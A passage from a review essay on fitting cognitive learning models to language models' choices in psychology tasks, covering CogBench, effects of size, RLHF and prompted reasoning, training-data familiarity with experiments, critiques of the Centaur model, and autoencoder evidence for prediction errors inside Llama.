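Their next experiment weakens that claim. They gave GPT-3 observations of three substances in wine casks, then told it either that A causes both B and C, or that B causes A, which causes C. Adding B by hand should make C more likely only under the second description. GPT-3 made the same predictions under both, so it didn't use the causal structure described in the prompt.

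The prompt also included the whole history. For people, one advantage of model-free learning is that it saves effort, because they can use a stored value instead of calculating one when they choose. A language model with the full list in its prompt doesn't need stored values. A high planning score could therefore come from reading the list rather than from looking ahead, and the contrast between low-effort habits and effortful planning may not apply to language models.

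### Versions that would separate the explanations

If the spaceships had arbitrary names, shuffled for every run, the player could not infer destinations from the names and would have to learn them from the list of arrivals. If the instructions said that each ship mostly goes to a different planet, ten rounds would typically give an ideal observer odds of about 30 to 1 in favour of the correct pairing. A run of 20 rounds would be enough to learn the pairing, but the player could plan with confidence only in about the second half, so longer runs would be better.

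Misleading names would provide a sharper test. Suppose the ship to planet Y usually lands on planet X, and the list of past rounds makes this clear. A planner and a player that follows names should then react to each outcome in opposite ways:

| After taking the ship "to planet Y" | Planner | Player that follows names |
|---|---|---|
| lands on X (common), treasures | stays | switches |
| lands on Y (rare), treasures | switches | stays |
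| lands on X (common), junk | switches | stays |
| lands on Y (rare), junk | stays | switches |

The interaction would be positive for the planner and negative for the other player. A language model that relied on the names over the evidence would also produce a negative interaction, even if it could plan, so researchers would also need to ask it where each ship usually lands.

Telling planning from fixed habits requires a different change to the task. Akam and colleagues suggest occasionally reversing the transitions, so that the option that mostly led to state a now mostly leads to state b. A fixed habit of choosing a particular option after winning in a particular state then stops working, while a planner that tracks the transitions can adjust. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* introduced such a task and compared it with a version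 whose transitions stayed fixed. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* also includes data from mice on both versions. It fits very small networks to the choices instead of assuming in advance that the player mixes two known strategies.

Reversals would make the prompt harder to follow, so a model might fail because the list of rounds confused it rather than because it can't plan. An older test from animal research is simpler. After an animal has learned that two levers give different foods, the experimenter makes one food unpleasant and checks whether the animal avoids the lever that delivered it. With a language model, the experimenter could end the prompt with the news that the aliens on planet X have run out of treasure, then ask which ship to take. If the ship names were arbitrary, the model could use this news only by connecting the planet to the ship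 that usually lands there.

Researchers could test how much the visible history matters by showing only the last few rounds, or by replacing the list with a summary of wins per ship that leaves out the planets. If the interaction persisted without the planets, the player would have to be responding to something other than transitions. Another concern is that a language model may recognise the spaceship story from its training data, since the story was in use with people by 2018.

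With a language model, a researcher can also do something impossible with people: take one history, write four versions of its last round, and record the probability that the model assigns to choosing each ship in the next round. Binz and Schulz recorded such probabilities for GPT-3's choices between gambles. The earlier rounds are identical, so earlier preferences can't differ between the four versions, and the comparison needs no correction for whether the last choice was right. Repeating the comparison with the planet names swapped throughout would show how much of the effect depends on the names.

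## How model size, fine-tuning and prompted reasoning shift the parameters

Most studies fit cognitive models to the choices of one language model or a handful, too few to show why the fitted parameters differ between language models. Possible causes include a language model's size (number of weights), any fine-tuning after it learned to predict text, and whether it writes out its reasoning before choosing.

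A base model has been trained only to predict text. Instruction tuning trains it further on instructions paired with suitable answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answers they preferred.

### Thirty-five models in seven experiments

The main evidence across many models comes from *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), which tested 35 language models in seven psychological experiments. The models, now outdated, included GPT-4, Claude-1 and Claude-2, and 24 were versions of Llama 2. These figures come from the preprint. The published version covers 40 models, and its broad conclusions are the same.

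The seven experiments yield ten measures of behaviour:

| Experiment | Measures | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| judging which urn a ball came from | weight on prior information, weight on new evidence | 100 |
| horizon task | directed exploration, random exploration | 100 |
| two machines that swap payouts, with confidence ratings | metacognition (how well confidence matches accuracy) | 10 |
| four casinos | learning rate, optimism (α⁺ − α⁻) | 10 |
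| two-step task | planning score | 100 |
| money now or more money later | temporal discounting | 1 |
| inflating a balloon that may burst | risk-taking | 10 |

Only the learning rate and optimism come from fitting the delta rule. The planning score is the interaction coefficient from the regression on stay probabilities, and the exploration scores are also regression coefficients. All models ran at a sampling temperature of zero.

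In CogBench, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared seven well-known models in detail. All but Google's text-bison had a very strong optimism bias. This agrees with the results of Schubert and colleagues, who used casinos with the same payout probabilities and 96 choices per run. The agreement doesn't help rule out other explanations, because the CogBench fits also lack a repetition term.

The models' learning rates tended to be high, but the inverse temperature β is not among the ten measures, so these rates don't show how strongly a model reacted to its latest outcome. In the urn task, the same models gave much more weight to prior information than to new evidence, which seems inconsistent with a general tendency to learn fast. As in people, a learning rate from one task may not apply to another.

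### Larger models score higher on planning

To find out which features of a model go with which behaviour, Coda-Forno and colleagues used a multilevel regression. In simplified form, it is

score = c₀ + u_family + c₁ · size + c₂ · RLHF + … + error

The term u_family is an offset shared by all versions of the same base model, which keeps the regression from treating ten versions of the smallest Llama 2 as unrelated.

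Model size predicted the planning score with a coefficient of 0.48 ± 0.22, and the reported z-value suggests that this margin is a 95% interval. Size also predicted better performance across the tasks. Neither the amount of training data nor the inclusion of code had a clear effect on the planning score or on performance.

According to the preprint's list, the 35 models descend from 12 separately trained models or stand-alone systems. The size effect depends on the differences between those 12, because fine-tuning doesn't change the number of weights in any of these models, and comparing versions of the same base model therefore provides no information about size.

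Some of the sizes are also guesses, because the developers hadn't published them. The list puts GPT-4 at 1,760 billion weights, Claude-1 at 100 billion and Claude-2 at 200 billion. GPT-4's figure accounts for about 92% of the variance in listed size, so a regression on these numbers would mostly compare GPT-4 with the other models. On a logarithmic scale, its share would be 27%. GPT-4 also scored well above the human average on planning, so it could strongly influence the coefficient.

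The link between size and planning rests on one study, by Coda-Forno and colleagues. All six closed models are listed as larger than any open one, so it is difficult to separate size from everything else their developers did differently. The study also reused Binz and Schulz's prompt, in which the ships' names give away their usual destinations, so a larger model could score higher by more reliably naming the planet where it had just found treasure.

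### RLHF and similarity to people

Coda-Forno and colleagues also treated each model's scores on all ten measures as a point in ten dimensions and calculated its distance from the human average. Models trained with RLHF were 11.7% closer on average. The researchers plotted the same scores on a two-dimensional map, mainly for visualisation. The RLHF models appeared about twice as close there, but the mapping method distorts distances.

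The 11.7% is a plain difference between group averages and doesn't come from the multilevel regression. The two groups differ in much besides RLHF:

| | Coded as trained with RLHF or a variant | Coded as without RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 11 | 24 |
| Average listed size | 250 billion weights | 30 billion weights |
| Closed models | 5 | 1 |
| Versions of Llama 2 | 6 | 18 |

The first group includes two Claude models trained with feedback from AI instead of people. It also includes two Vicuna models, whose developers fine-tuned Llama 2 on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Vicuna learned to imitate ChatGPT's answers, so coding it as RLHF is doubtful. Without Vicuna, the only open models in the sample with RLHF were four chat versions of Llama 2.

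The distance also depends on how the researchers scaled the measures. In their comparison of the seven well-known models, a player choosing at random scores 0 on each measure and the average person scores 1. A measure on which people differ little from a random player can therefore account for most of the distance. In Lefebvre and colleagues' first group, the average learning rates for wins and losses differed by only 0.14. With that as the human reference, Claude v1.3's difference of 0.77 would give it an optimism score of 5.5. A model with this score that matched people on the other nine measures would be 4.5 units from the human average, farther than a player choosing at random on all ten, who would be 3.2 units away.

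The multilevel regression linked RLHF to better metacognition, with a coefficient of 0.46, but the metacognition measure doesn't concern how a model learns from rewards.

Newer evidence suggests the opposite. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training, which covers everything done after the initial training on text, reduced human-likeness in every model family, whether it was meant to improve instruction following, reasoning or image handling. Newer base models were generally more human-like than older ones, but post-training also reduced human-likeness more in newer models.

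Both results could be correct, because they concern different kinds of similarity. CogBench has a model perform a task and compares its behaviour with the average person's. The newer study is about how well models can stand in for people, and uses Psych-201, a resource for studying human behaviour.

If human-likeness means assigning high probability to what people actually chose, sharper choices alone can reduce it. Suppose people choose the better of two machines 70% of the time:

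| Probability the model gives the better machine | Average log-likelihood per human choice |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.61 |
| 0.50 (guessing) | −0.69 |
| 0.95 | −0.93 |

The last model gives the highest probability to the machine most people choose, but it predicts their choices worse than random guessing. Post-training that raised a model's inverse temperature could therefore make it worse at predicting human choices without changing how it learns from rewards.

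The newer study is better evidence about post-training in general because it compares matched versions of each model. But it is weaker evidence about reward learning, since its largest losses were in psycholinguistics and reasoning. The two studies don't support a general claim that RLHF makes learning parameters more humanlike.

### A base model and its chat version

CogBench contains a few matched pairs, and Coda-Forno and colleagues discuss one, the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 and its chat version. The two performed similarly on all tasks but behaved very differently on three measures. The base version preferred to receive money sooner, while the chat version was much more willing to wait. In the balloon task, they went to opposite extremes of risk-taking but earned the same score. The chat version was the only one of the seven well-known models that showed more random exploration than people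 did.

Those three measures don't include the learning rate or optimism. Fine-tuning may have left both largely unchanged, but ten runs per model could easily be too few to detect a moderate change. Schubert and colleagues' t-statistic implies that the difference between Claude v1.3's two learning rates had a standard deviation of about 0.27 across runs. If the Llama 2 models varied as much, ten runs of each would give the change in optimism between them a 95% margin of error of about 0.25, nearly twice the average human bias of 0.14.

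None of CogBench's regressions uses the learning rate or optimism as the outcome. CogBench therefore shows that optimism was common among the models of its time, but not whether size or RLHF increases it. The untuned Gemma-7B shows relative value encoding, so fine-tuning isn't necessary for this bias, although it might still strengthen or weaken it.

### Asking the model to reason first

Prompting experiments change the prompt but not the model, so they avoid the problem of comparing models that differ in many ways. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested two additions to the prompt on GPT-4, Claude-1, Claude-2, text-bison and Llama 2. The chain-of-thought instruction was to break the problem into smaller steps and reason through each one. The "take a step back" instruction was to identify the key concepts and principles first, then use them to reason. Both allowed up to 300 tokens, compared with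 one in the standard version.

| Change from the standard prompt | Chain of thought | Take a step back |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy in the urn task | +9% | +3% |
| planning score in the two-step task | +65% | +119% |

These are averages over the five models, giving more weight to those with more precise results. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that working in steps helps with calculation, while stepping back helps a model represent the structure of a problem. They call the comparison an initial observation.

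A higher planning score doesn't necessarily mean more planning, because the interaction coefficient also grows with the inverse temperature. In the simplified two-step task from the previous section, with a learning rate of 0.3, the coefficients are

b₁ = 0.3β(1 − w)

b₃ = 0.12βw

Here b₁ is the effect of reward, b₃ is the interaction and w is the weight on planning. Starting from the median human w of 0.39 and a β of 5, two different changes would raise the interaction by 119%:

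| | w | β | Reward effect b₁ | Interaction b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard prompt | 0.39 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| more planning | 0.85 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| more consistent choices | 0.39 | 10.9 | 2.00 | 0.51 |

The reward effect falls if reasoning makes the model plan more and rises if reasoning only makes its choices more consistent, so it can distinguish the two explanations. CogBench's planning score uses only the interaction, but its regression also includes a reward term, so a simple first check would be to compare the reward coefficient with and without reasoning.

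The 65% rise in the planning score could realistically reflect more consistent choices instead of more planning. In Zhang and colleagues' two-machine games, thinking raised β, the choice-consistency parameter, by between 11% and 200% in all five comparisons. The 65% rise is within that range, but those games had no second stage, so they can't show what happened in the two-step task. The claim that prompting increases planning comes from CogBench alone, and the five models it tested are obsolete.

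### Models trained to reason

Current reasoning models learn to write long chains of thought during training, and users can often set how much effort they spend. Guiomar and colleagues included such models in their four-button task, along with models that could write up to 500 tokens of reasoning and models that had to answer with a single token. They estimated how much the success rate of each group rose between games with 2 rounds of evidence and games with 15:

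| Condition | Average rise in success rate |
|---|---|
| reasoning models at high effort | 40.0 points |
| up to 500 tokens of reasoning | about 11 points |
| single-token answer | about 3 points |

A short chain of thought and trained reasoning at high effort are therefore not interchangeable, at least when a task requires combining many observations. The groups contain different models, so the amount of reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

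Comparing the same eight models at low and high effort removes that problem. High effort mainly improved the conclusions models drew from the evidence. Fewer invalid answers might explain some of the improvement, but the pattern remained when Guiomar and colleagues excluded games with invalid choices during sampling. In the remaining games, high effort reduced inference loss by 10.4 points and sampling loss by 3.9.

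The fitted equations in that study have no learning rate, but they do have a memory parameter with a similar role. If m is that parameter and is positive, evidence that arrived k rounds ago has a weight of

exp(−mk)

At m = 0, the player weights all past outcomes equally. Higher values mean faster forgetting. In the delta rule, each new outcome multiplies the weight of an option's past rewards by 1 − α, so a learning rate of 0.3 gives the same forgetting per step as an m of about 0.36. A negative m means the player gives the earliest outcomes the most weight. The standard delta rule can't represent this pattern because it never gives an older outcome more weight than a newer one.

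Guiomar and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning led models to accumulate evidence and turn beliefs into choices more like humans do. The change in how models turn beliefs into choices fits with the sharper final choices described earlier. But the task doesn't reward individual button presses, so the results may not carry over to learning rates in bandit tasks.

### Training on bandit tasks

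Another way to control for differences between models is to compare the same model before and after training on the task. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) fine-tunes two instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, on bandit tasks with five options. One method trains them to imitate the upper confidence bound algorithm, which favours options it has tried less often, using 32,000 examples of its choices with written reasons. The study's subtitle refers to an "emergent exploitation bias", a tendency to favour the option that currently looks best.

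The study's prompt would be a poor basis for fitting a learning rate. It summarises the history as the number of times the model chose each option and that option's average reward, which leaves out the order of the outcomes. A model that sees only this summary can't give recent rewards more weight. If it follows the averages, its effective learning rate falls as outcomes accumulate, as a Bayesian learner's does, so a constant learning rate can't describe its learning.

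*LLMs are Greedy Agents* reports that frequency bias fell after reward training. This drop is evidence about one cause of repetition, but it was not measured by fitting a repetition weight.

To measure how training changes the parameters, researchers could give the base, instruction-tuned and reward-trained versions of one open-weight model the same full list of outcomes, with the same machine labels and random draws. Chat models expect a conversation with special markers and base models don't, so a difference between them could come from the prompt format rather than the training. Running the chat version with and without the markers would show how much the format matters.

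Such a study would need far more than ten runs per version. If the asymmetry varied between runs as much as it did in Claude v1.3, measuring a change in α⁺ − α⁻ to within 0.05 would take about 225 runs of each version, or 21,600 choices in the casino task. Using the same random draws for every version could reduce the number of runs needed if runs with the same draws produced similar estimates.

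## When the model already knows the experiment

A language model's training text may include descriptions of an experiment it is later tested on. The casino task, the horizon task and the two-step task come from published papers, which describe the instructions, the payout probabilities and what people typically did. Researchers usually can't check whether a model was trained on these papers, because developers rarely publish their full training text.

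A model's familiarity with famous puzzles can make its answers misleading. Binz and Schulz tested GPT-3 on 12 short problems, many from well-known studies. It answered six correctly and made typically human mistakes on the other six. In one problem, the player sees four cards and must say which to turn over to test a rule. GPT-3 gave the correct answer, A and 7, when the prompt listed the cards as A, K, 4 and 7. When the order was 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K, although the order doesn't affect the logic.

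### Three kinds of familiarity

Item memory is recall of a particular text, such as the answer to a puzzle or the choices in a published session. Structural knowledge is knowing how a type of task works, for instance that one machine usually pays better or that the machines may swap partway through. Behavioural knowledge is knowing what people are reported to do. Each would distort the results in its own way:

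| | Learning rate | Planning score | Resemblance to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item memory | reflects the remembered choices, not the outcomes in the prompt | reflects the original player's planning | very high, but only for remembered sessions |
| Structural knowledge | higher or lower, depending on what the model expects | higher, if the model already knows the transitions | higher, if people had the same expectations |
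| Behavioural knowledge | could copy the human asymmetry | could copy the human mix of planning and habit | higher, without a shared way of learning |

Structural knowledge can have a large effect. Suppose a player knows that one machine pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, and has just won ten times in a row on machine A. A player who believes that the machines never change needs 11 losses in a row before B looks better. One who believes they have a 10% chance of swapping after each trial needs only two. Both players use the outcomes optimally given their beliefs, but a delta-rule fit would give the second player a much higher learning rate for losses.

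Behavioural knowledge is harder to rule out. Schubert and colleagues' small networks showed the asymmetry between wins and losses without being trained on human text, but Claude could still have learned it from text about people. Zhang and colleagues told the model in the prompt that it was a real human, which invited imitation. But imitation is a poor explanation for behaviour unlike people's, such as the DeepSeek models staying with a planet after nearly every loss.

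### What fresh rewards rule out

Binz and Schulz drew new rewards for every run, which is a good defence against item memory. A casino run of 96 visits, each ending in a win or a loss, has 2⁹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸) possible outcome sequences, so the one a model gets is almost certainly not in its training data.

New rewards leave the instructions, number of trials and payout probabilities unchanged, so structural and behavioural knowledge remain just as useful. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) draws a similar distinction for exam-style benchmarks. Paraphrasing a question, which is roughly equivalent to changing the rewards in a bandit task, counters word-for-word memory, but detecting knowledge spread across many texts requires new material.

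### Psych-101 and Centaur

Public collections of human experiments written as text add to the exposure. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best known, Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, including the horizon task and the spaceship version of the two-step task. Each entry is one participant's complete session, with instructions, choices and any feedback.

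Anyone can download the main part of Psych-101, but the test portion requires a request for access. A developer who trained a model on the main part would give it detailed knowledge of how the experiments are structured and how people behaved in them, in nearly the same format as researchers' prompts. More collections are following, including the *Cross-Centaur* (2026) dataset, which started with 273,343 decisions and includes a two-armed bandit task.

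Binz and colleagues created Centaur by fine-tuning Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on data from 90% of the participants to predict their choices. For the remaining participants, Centaur assigned a typical probability of 0.64 to the choice they actually made, compared with 0.56 for Llama without fine-tuning and 0.57 for established cognitive models. Centaur is useful for studying familiarity because researchers know which experiments it was fine-tuned on.

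They also checked whether the original Llama had memorised the Psych-101 prompts. They measured how the model's log-probability accumulates over a text. In a memorised passage, the next words soon become nearly certain, so the curve flattens early. They found no sign of memorisation. However, the check covered only the text before the first human choice, and it tests for memorised wording, so a model that had learned about the two-step task from research papers could still pass. The result also doesn't apply to models whose developers collected training text after Psych-101 came out.

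### New stories and new structures

One way to test for familiarity is to change the task's cover story. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the magic-carpet version of the two-step task, which Psych-101 doesn't include, and on a bandit task with three machines. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood per choice, where lower is better.

| Task | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model | Guessing |
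|---|---|---|---|---|
| two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| bandit task with three machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.10 |

Centaur did best on both tasks, but neither was far from its training data. The carpet version changes only the names in the task, and Llama's training data may already have included descriptions of it. Psych-101 has no other bandit task with exactly three machines, but it has some with more. The cognitive model was also a weak baseline in the three-machine task, because Binz and colleagues had fitted its parameters to the two-machine horizon task.

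In a wider test, Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and compared them with versions that had not been trained on it. All 14 beat the best of those versions on held-out participants from experiments in the training data, but only three did on 18 new experiments. Most of the 14 were smaller than that best version, which has 14 billion weights, so size accounts for part of the difference. Even so, training on human choices helped much more reliably in experiments that were in the training data.

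Researchers who use Centaur treat this as a practical limit. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) uses it successfully on a task close to its training data and lists distance from that data as a reason to turn to human participants. The task gave no feedback and its trials were independent, so the success is little evidence about learning from reward.

Information about an experiment's structure can also come from the prompt. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) told five general language models how the two-step task is structured and included an example of its rewards. They report that these models, which had not been trained on Psych-101, then predicted human choices about as well as Centaur. If so, closely matching people's choices in this task may require little more than information about how the task works.

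The probability estimates are shaky, though, because Da Pelo and colleagues obtained each one by asking for the same choice 150 times at a sampling temperature of zero. At that setting, answers differ largely because of irregularities in how the service runs the model, so the answer frequencies are a poor measure of the model's probabilities. Da Pelo and colleagues themselves call the comparison with Centaur descriptive.

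### Instructions that contradict the task

A model that relies on familiarity should keep making the usual choices even when the instructions tell it to do something else. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best, including a bandit task and another reinforcement-learning task. They changed the prompt in three ways:

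| Change to the prompt | Tasks on which Centaur still beat the cognitive models |
|---|---|
| no instructions, but the full record of choices and outcomes | 4 of 4 |
| a false instruction always to answer J, with the full record | 4 of 4 |
| only the participant's past choices | 2 of 4 |

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reaches a similar conclusion. It reports that Centaur can outperform cognitive models without a description of the task, but does worse than them in other tasks when its prompt omits the past choices.

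The result for the false instruction is weaker than it looks. The participants had followed the original instructions, so the record shows someone who keeps pressing other keys despite being told to press J. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what a participant does next, and the best prediction from such a record is that the person will keep ignoring the instruction. The first choice would be a fairer test, because no earlier choices contradict the instruction.

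Success with only the past choices doesn't prove a shortcut either, because past choices carry information about the rewards, as in Xie's simulations. All three changes also made Centaur's predictions significantly worse, so it did use what Liu and Ding had removed or replaced.

In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, says that four tasks are too few to refute the whole approach but enough to shift the burden of proof. The article reports that the Centaur team had not responded to questions about the criticism by publication.

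Oh and Gobet provide the most direct counter-evidence, using models trained in the same way. In about 30 experiments, they kept the sentences of each record but replaced the details of the stimuli and outcomes with placeholders. This removed 75.7% of what they call learned information and made the predictions worse than guessing. The models therefore didn't rely only on past choices and the layout of the text.

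Some of that loss could come from the placeholders themselves, because the models had never seen text like them in training. Liu and Ding acknowledge that the same could be true of their altered prompts. Oh and Gobet's result shows that the models use feedback, but it doesn't show how much they expected of the task before the feedback arrived.

### Predicting a person and playing the game

In all these tests, the model predicts a person's next choice from that person's record. In the studies that fit learning rates to language models, the model plays the task itself, and its own choices go into the prompt. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) show in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that doing well at one of these doesn't guarantee doing well at the other.

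The first task had two machines that paid out 80% and 20% of the time, and these rates swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated delta-rule learner better than Llama did. But when Centaur played the task itself, its average response to the swap was weak. In some of its 32 runs it stayed with the first machine to the end, and in others it seemed to alternate almost at random. Llama switched more like the simulated learner than Centaur did.

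In fits to the runs without a switch, a very low learning rate for losses was hard to distinguish from a strong habit. Training on human choices may have produced this behaviour, since predicting that a person will repeat their last choice is often accurate, but a player who repeats their own last choice can get stuck.

On the horizon task, Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, playing by itself, explored lesser-known machines about as much as people do. Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't adjust its exploration to the number of choices left, which is the effect the task was designed to measure. Both findings could be right, because Centaur could match people's average level of exploration while exploring equally in short and long games, even though exploration is more useful in long ones.

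For the two-step task, Binz and colleagues report that some of Centaur's runs looked purely model-free, others purely model-based and the rest mixed, much like a group of people. We would expect this from a model trained to continue many people's records. A single run's planning score would then describe the kind of participant the run resembled, and the average score across runs would depend on who was in the training data.

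Training on human data doesn't give a model human limits. O'Grady (2025) wrote in a news report for *Science* that critics noted Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and react at superhuman speed.

### Testing an ordinary language model

These studies measure only how well a model predicts or imitates people. Finding out how much familiarity with an experiment changes the learning rate or planning score of a general model such as GPT-5.2 would require tests on the learning tasks themselves.

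The simplest way to test for familiarity is to show the model the prompt and ask which study it comes from and what people usually do in it. Researchers should ask in a separate conversation so that the question can't affect the choices. A correct answer would show that the model recognises the task, but not that it uses this knowledge when choosing. The model may still be familiar with the task if it answers wrongly, because it can know how bandit tasks work without being able to name a paper.

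A further step is to make the whole prompt neutral. Schubert and colleagues labelled their machines with random letters, but the prompt still mentioned casinos, slot machines and dollars. Replacing these with "contexts", "options" and "points" would remove the story. If the fitted learning rates changed although the payouts were the same, the story had been affecting them. Unchanged rates would not rule out the use of structural knowledge, because two options that repeatedly pay something or nothing are still easy to recognise as a bandit task.

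Changing the rules tests structural knowledge more directly. Suppose the machine just chosen pays 25% of the time after a win and 75% after a loss, and the other machine does the reverse. The best strategy is then to switch after a win and stay after a loss, the opposite of the usual one. A model that learns from the list of outcomes should gradually adopt this strategy, while one that relies on experience with ordinary bandit tasks would keep returning to machines that have just paid. The standard delta rule can't describe the correct strategy, so researchers should first compare how often the model stays after wins and after losses.

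To test whether a model's knowledge of human behaviour affects its choices, researchers could train two copies of an open-weight model on invented papers. One copy's papers would report that people learn more from losses than from wins, and the other's would report the opposite. Both copies would then play the same casino task. If the asymmetry in each copy's fitted learning rates shifted towards what its papers claimed, the model's choices would depend partly on claims about people in its training data.

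A model might also recognise that it is in an experiment without knowing which one. This affects the fits only if it changes the model's choices. To check, researchers could present the same outcomes as routine work, such as choosing between two suppliers that deliver on time or late, and compare the fitted parameters. They would need several such scenarios, because a model may expect suppliers to be more reliable than slot machines, which would also affect the fitted learning rates.

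## Do the fits reveal the algorithm the model runs?

A good fit by the delta rule would not show that a language model keeps a value for each option and corrects it after every outcome, even if the model had never come across the experiment. A different calculation leads to exactly the same choices.

### Updating a value or rereading the list

Applying the delta rule to an option's outcomes r₁ to rₙ, one after another, gives

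Vₙ = (1 − α)ⁿ V₀ + α[rₙ + (1 − α)rₙ₋₁ + (1 − α)²rₙ₋₂ + … + (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹r₁]

V₀ is the starting value. Each reward's weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − α with every later outcome of the same option. With α at 0.3 and a starting value of 0.5, a win, a loss and another win move the value to 0.65, then 0.455, then 0.6185. A player that stored no value could go through the list of outcomes before each choice and add up the same terms:

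| Item | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| latest outcome, a win | 0.300 | 0.3000 |
| outcome before that, a loss | 0.210 | 0.0000 |
| oldest outcome, a win | 0.147 | 0.1470 |
| starting value of 0.5 | 0.343 | 0.1715 |
| total | 1.000 | 0.6185 |

With the same β, both players choose each option with the same probability. This is true for every sequence of outcomes and every α, so we cannot tell the players apart by their choices, however many we observe.

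Transformers are well suited to rereading. Their attention mechanism scores earlier positions in the text, converts the scores into weights with a softmax and uses the weights to average what those positions contain. If the score for a machine's outcomes drops by 0.36 with each step back, the weight is multiplied by about 0.7 each time, as in a delta rule with α at 0.3. An expectation created by the instructions could serve as the starting value.

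Some kinds of rereading would be detectable in the choices. Suppose the model weights each outcome by how far back its line is in the text, whichever machine the line describes, and uses no starting value. If machine A loses and then wins on the next line, its estimate is 0.59. If five plays of machine B come between the two outcomes, the estimate is 0.89, because the loss is further back. The delta rule gives 0.545 in both cases. Researchers could look for this spacing effect in existing data.

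The experiments resend the whole list on every trial, so the model can start from the text alone each time, and any updating would have to happen within a single pass through it. At each line, the network would calculate an option's new value from the value it had calculated at that option's previous line, and the final question would need only the latest values. Each update takes at least one layer, because a layer can use only what earlier layers have calculated at earlier lines. A network with 80 layers could therefore chain at most 80 updates before a one-word answer, while in a 250-trial run with two planets as the options, one planet has at least 125 outcomes. This limit would be hard to detect from the choices, because with α at 0.1, all outcomes more than 80 updates back have a combined weight of 0.0002.

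### When the learning rate falls with experience

A learning rate of 1/n turns the delta rule into plain averaging:

Vₙ = Vₙ₋₁ + (1/n)(rₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = [(n − 1)Vₙ₋₁ + rₙ] / n

If Vₙ₋₁ is the average of the first n − 1 rewards, then (n − 1)Vₙ₋₁ is their sum, and Vₙ is the average of all n rewards. The first outcome completely replaces the starting value because the learning rate starts at 1. A player that counts wins and divides by the number of plays therefore makes the same choices as a delta-rule learner whose rate falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

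If a player tracks the running average of its outcomes, a fit with a fixed learning rate returns a compromise that depends on the length of the run. Suppose a machine pays half the time and a fixed-rate learner starts with an estimate of 0.5. Over ten outcomes, a learning rate of about 0.27 keeps the learner's estimates closest to the running average, measured by squared error. Over 50 outcomes, the best rate is about 0.07. A likelihood fit weights errors somewhat differently, but it would also return a lower rate for the longer run. Two studies could therefore report very different learning rates for the same player only because one used more trials.

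A researcher could detect this by estimating the learning rate separately for early and late outcomes of each machine. The two estimates should be similar if the learner uses a fixed rate, but the late estimate should be much lower if it averages outcomes.

### How researchers read a good fit

Schubert and colleagues describe their equations as "simplified but interpretable" models of choice behaviour. The best argument for treating the fits as descriptions is that they hold whether the network updates value estimates or rereads earlier outcomes. But a description covers only the conditions in which researchers have tested it. For example, a number that describes the averaging player's short runs can be wrong for longer ones. Researchers who want only a description can address this by testing the fit on runs of other lengths.

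Hayes and colleagues call their fits an "interpretable, mechanistic account" of learning from the prompt. They contrast benchmarks, which measure how well a model performs, with experiments that examine how it does so. In favour of this reading, a fitted algorithm can be tested. It can fail to reproduce the choices, and it predicts a value and a prediction error for every trial, which researchers can look for inside the network, much as neuroscientists did with dopamine neurons. The obvious objection is that updating a stored value and rereading past rewards can produce the same choices. A defender could answer that these are two ways of carrying out one algorithm, which weights rewards by recency. That is a reasonable use of "algorithm", but it gives up the claim about stored values and prediction errors.

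The most sceptical reading is that fits mislead. A fitting program returns a learning rate even for a system that doesn't learn by correcting errors, and the parameter's name then suggests a process that may not exist. Earlier sections gave examples, including a habit of repetition that looks like optimism and a network that could produce a planner's choices from a fixed habit. Researchers found these errors by simulating the alternatives and comparing models, so the method can correct itself, but only when the alternatives predict different choices. Distinguishing alternatives that predict the same choices requires examining the language model's internal workings.

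### Looking for prediction errors inside Llama

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama 3 70B, a model that newer ones have since replaced. They looked for the temporal-difference error, which extends the prediction error to tasks with several steps:

δ = r + γ · (value of the best option in the next state) − (value of the option just chosen)

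The discount factor γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose going left is currently worth 6 points and leads to a state whose best option is worth 9. The move itself earns nothing, but the error δ is 0 + 0.99 × 9 − 6 = 2.91, so the value of going left rises. When no state follows, as in a bandit task, δ is the ordinary prediction error. Learning values from these errors is called Q-learning.

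Llama represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers, which 80 successive layers revise. A single number is often involved in several unrelated concepts, so Demircan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. These are small additional networks that learn to reconstruct the numbers from a set of features, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. They trained a separate autoencoder for each layer and task, then checked which features rose and fell with the errors of a simulated Q-learner.

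The first task was a simple, deterministic two-step game. Going left led to a state marked by an apple, going right led to one marked by an orange, and a second choice there earned points. Llama played 100 runs of 30 episodes, with random moves in the first seven episodes. It scored well above chance, but the 8-billion-parameter version did not.

The researchers compared three behavioural models by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better:

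| Model of Llama's choices | Score |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2,729 |
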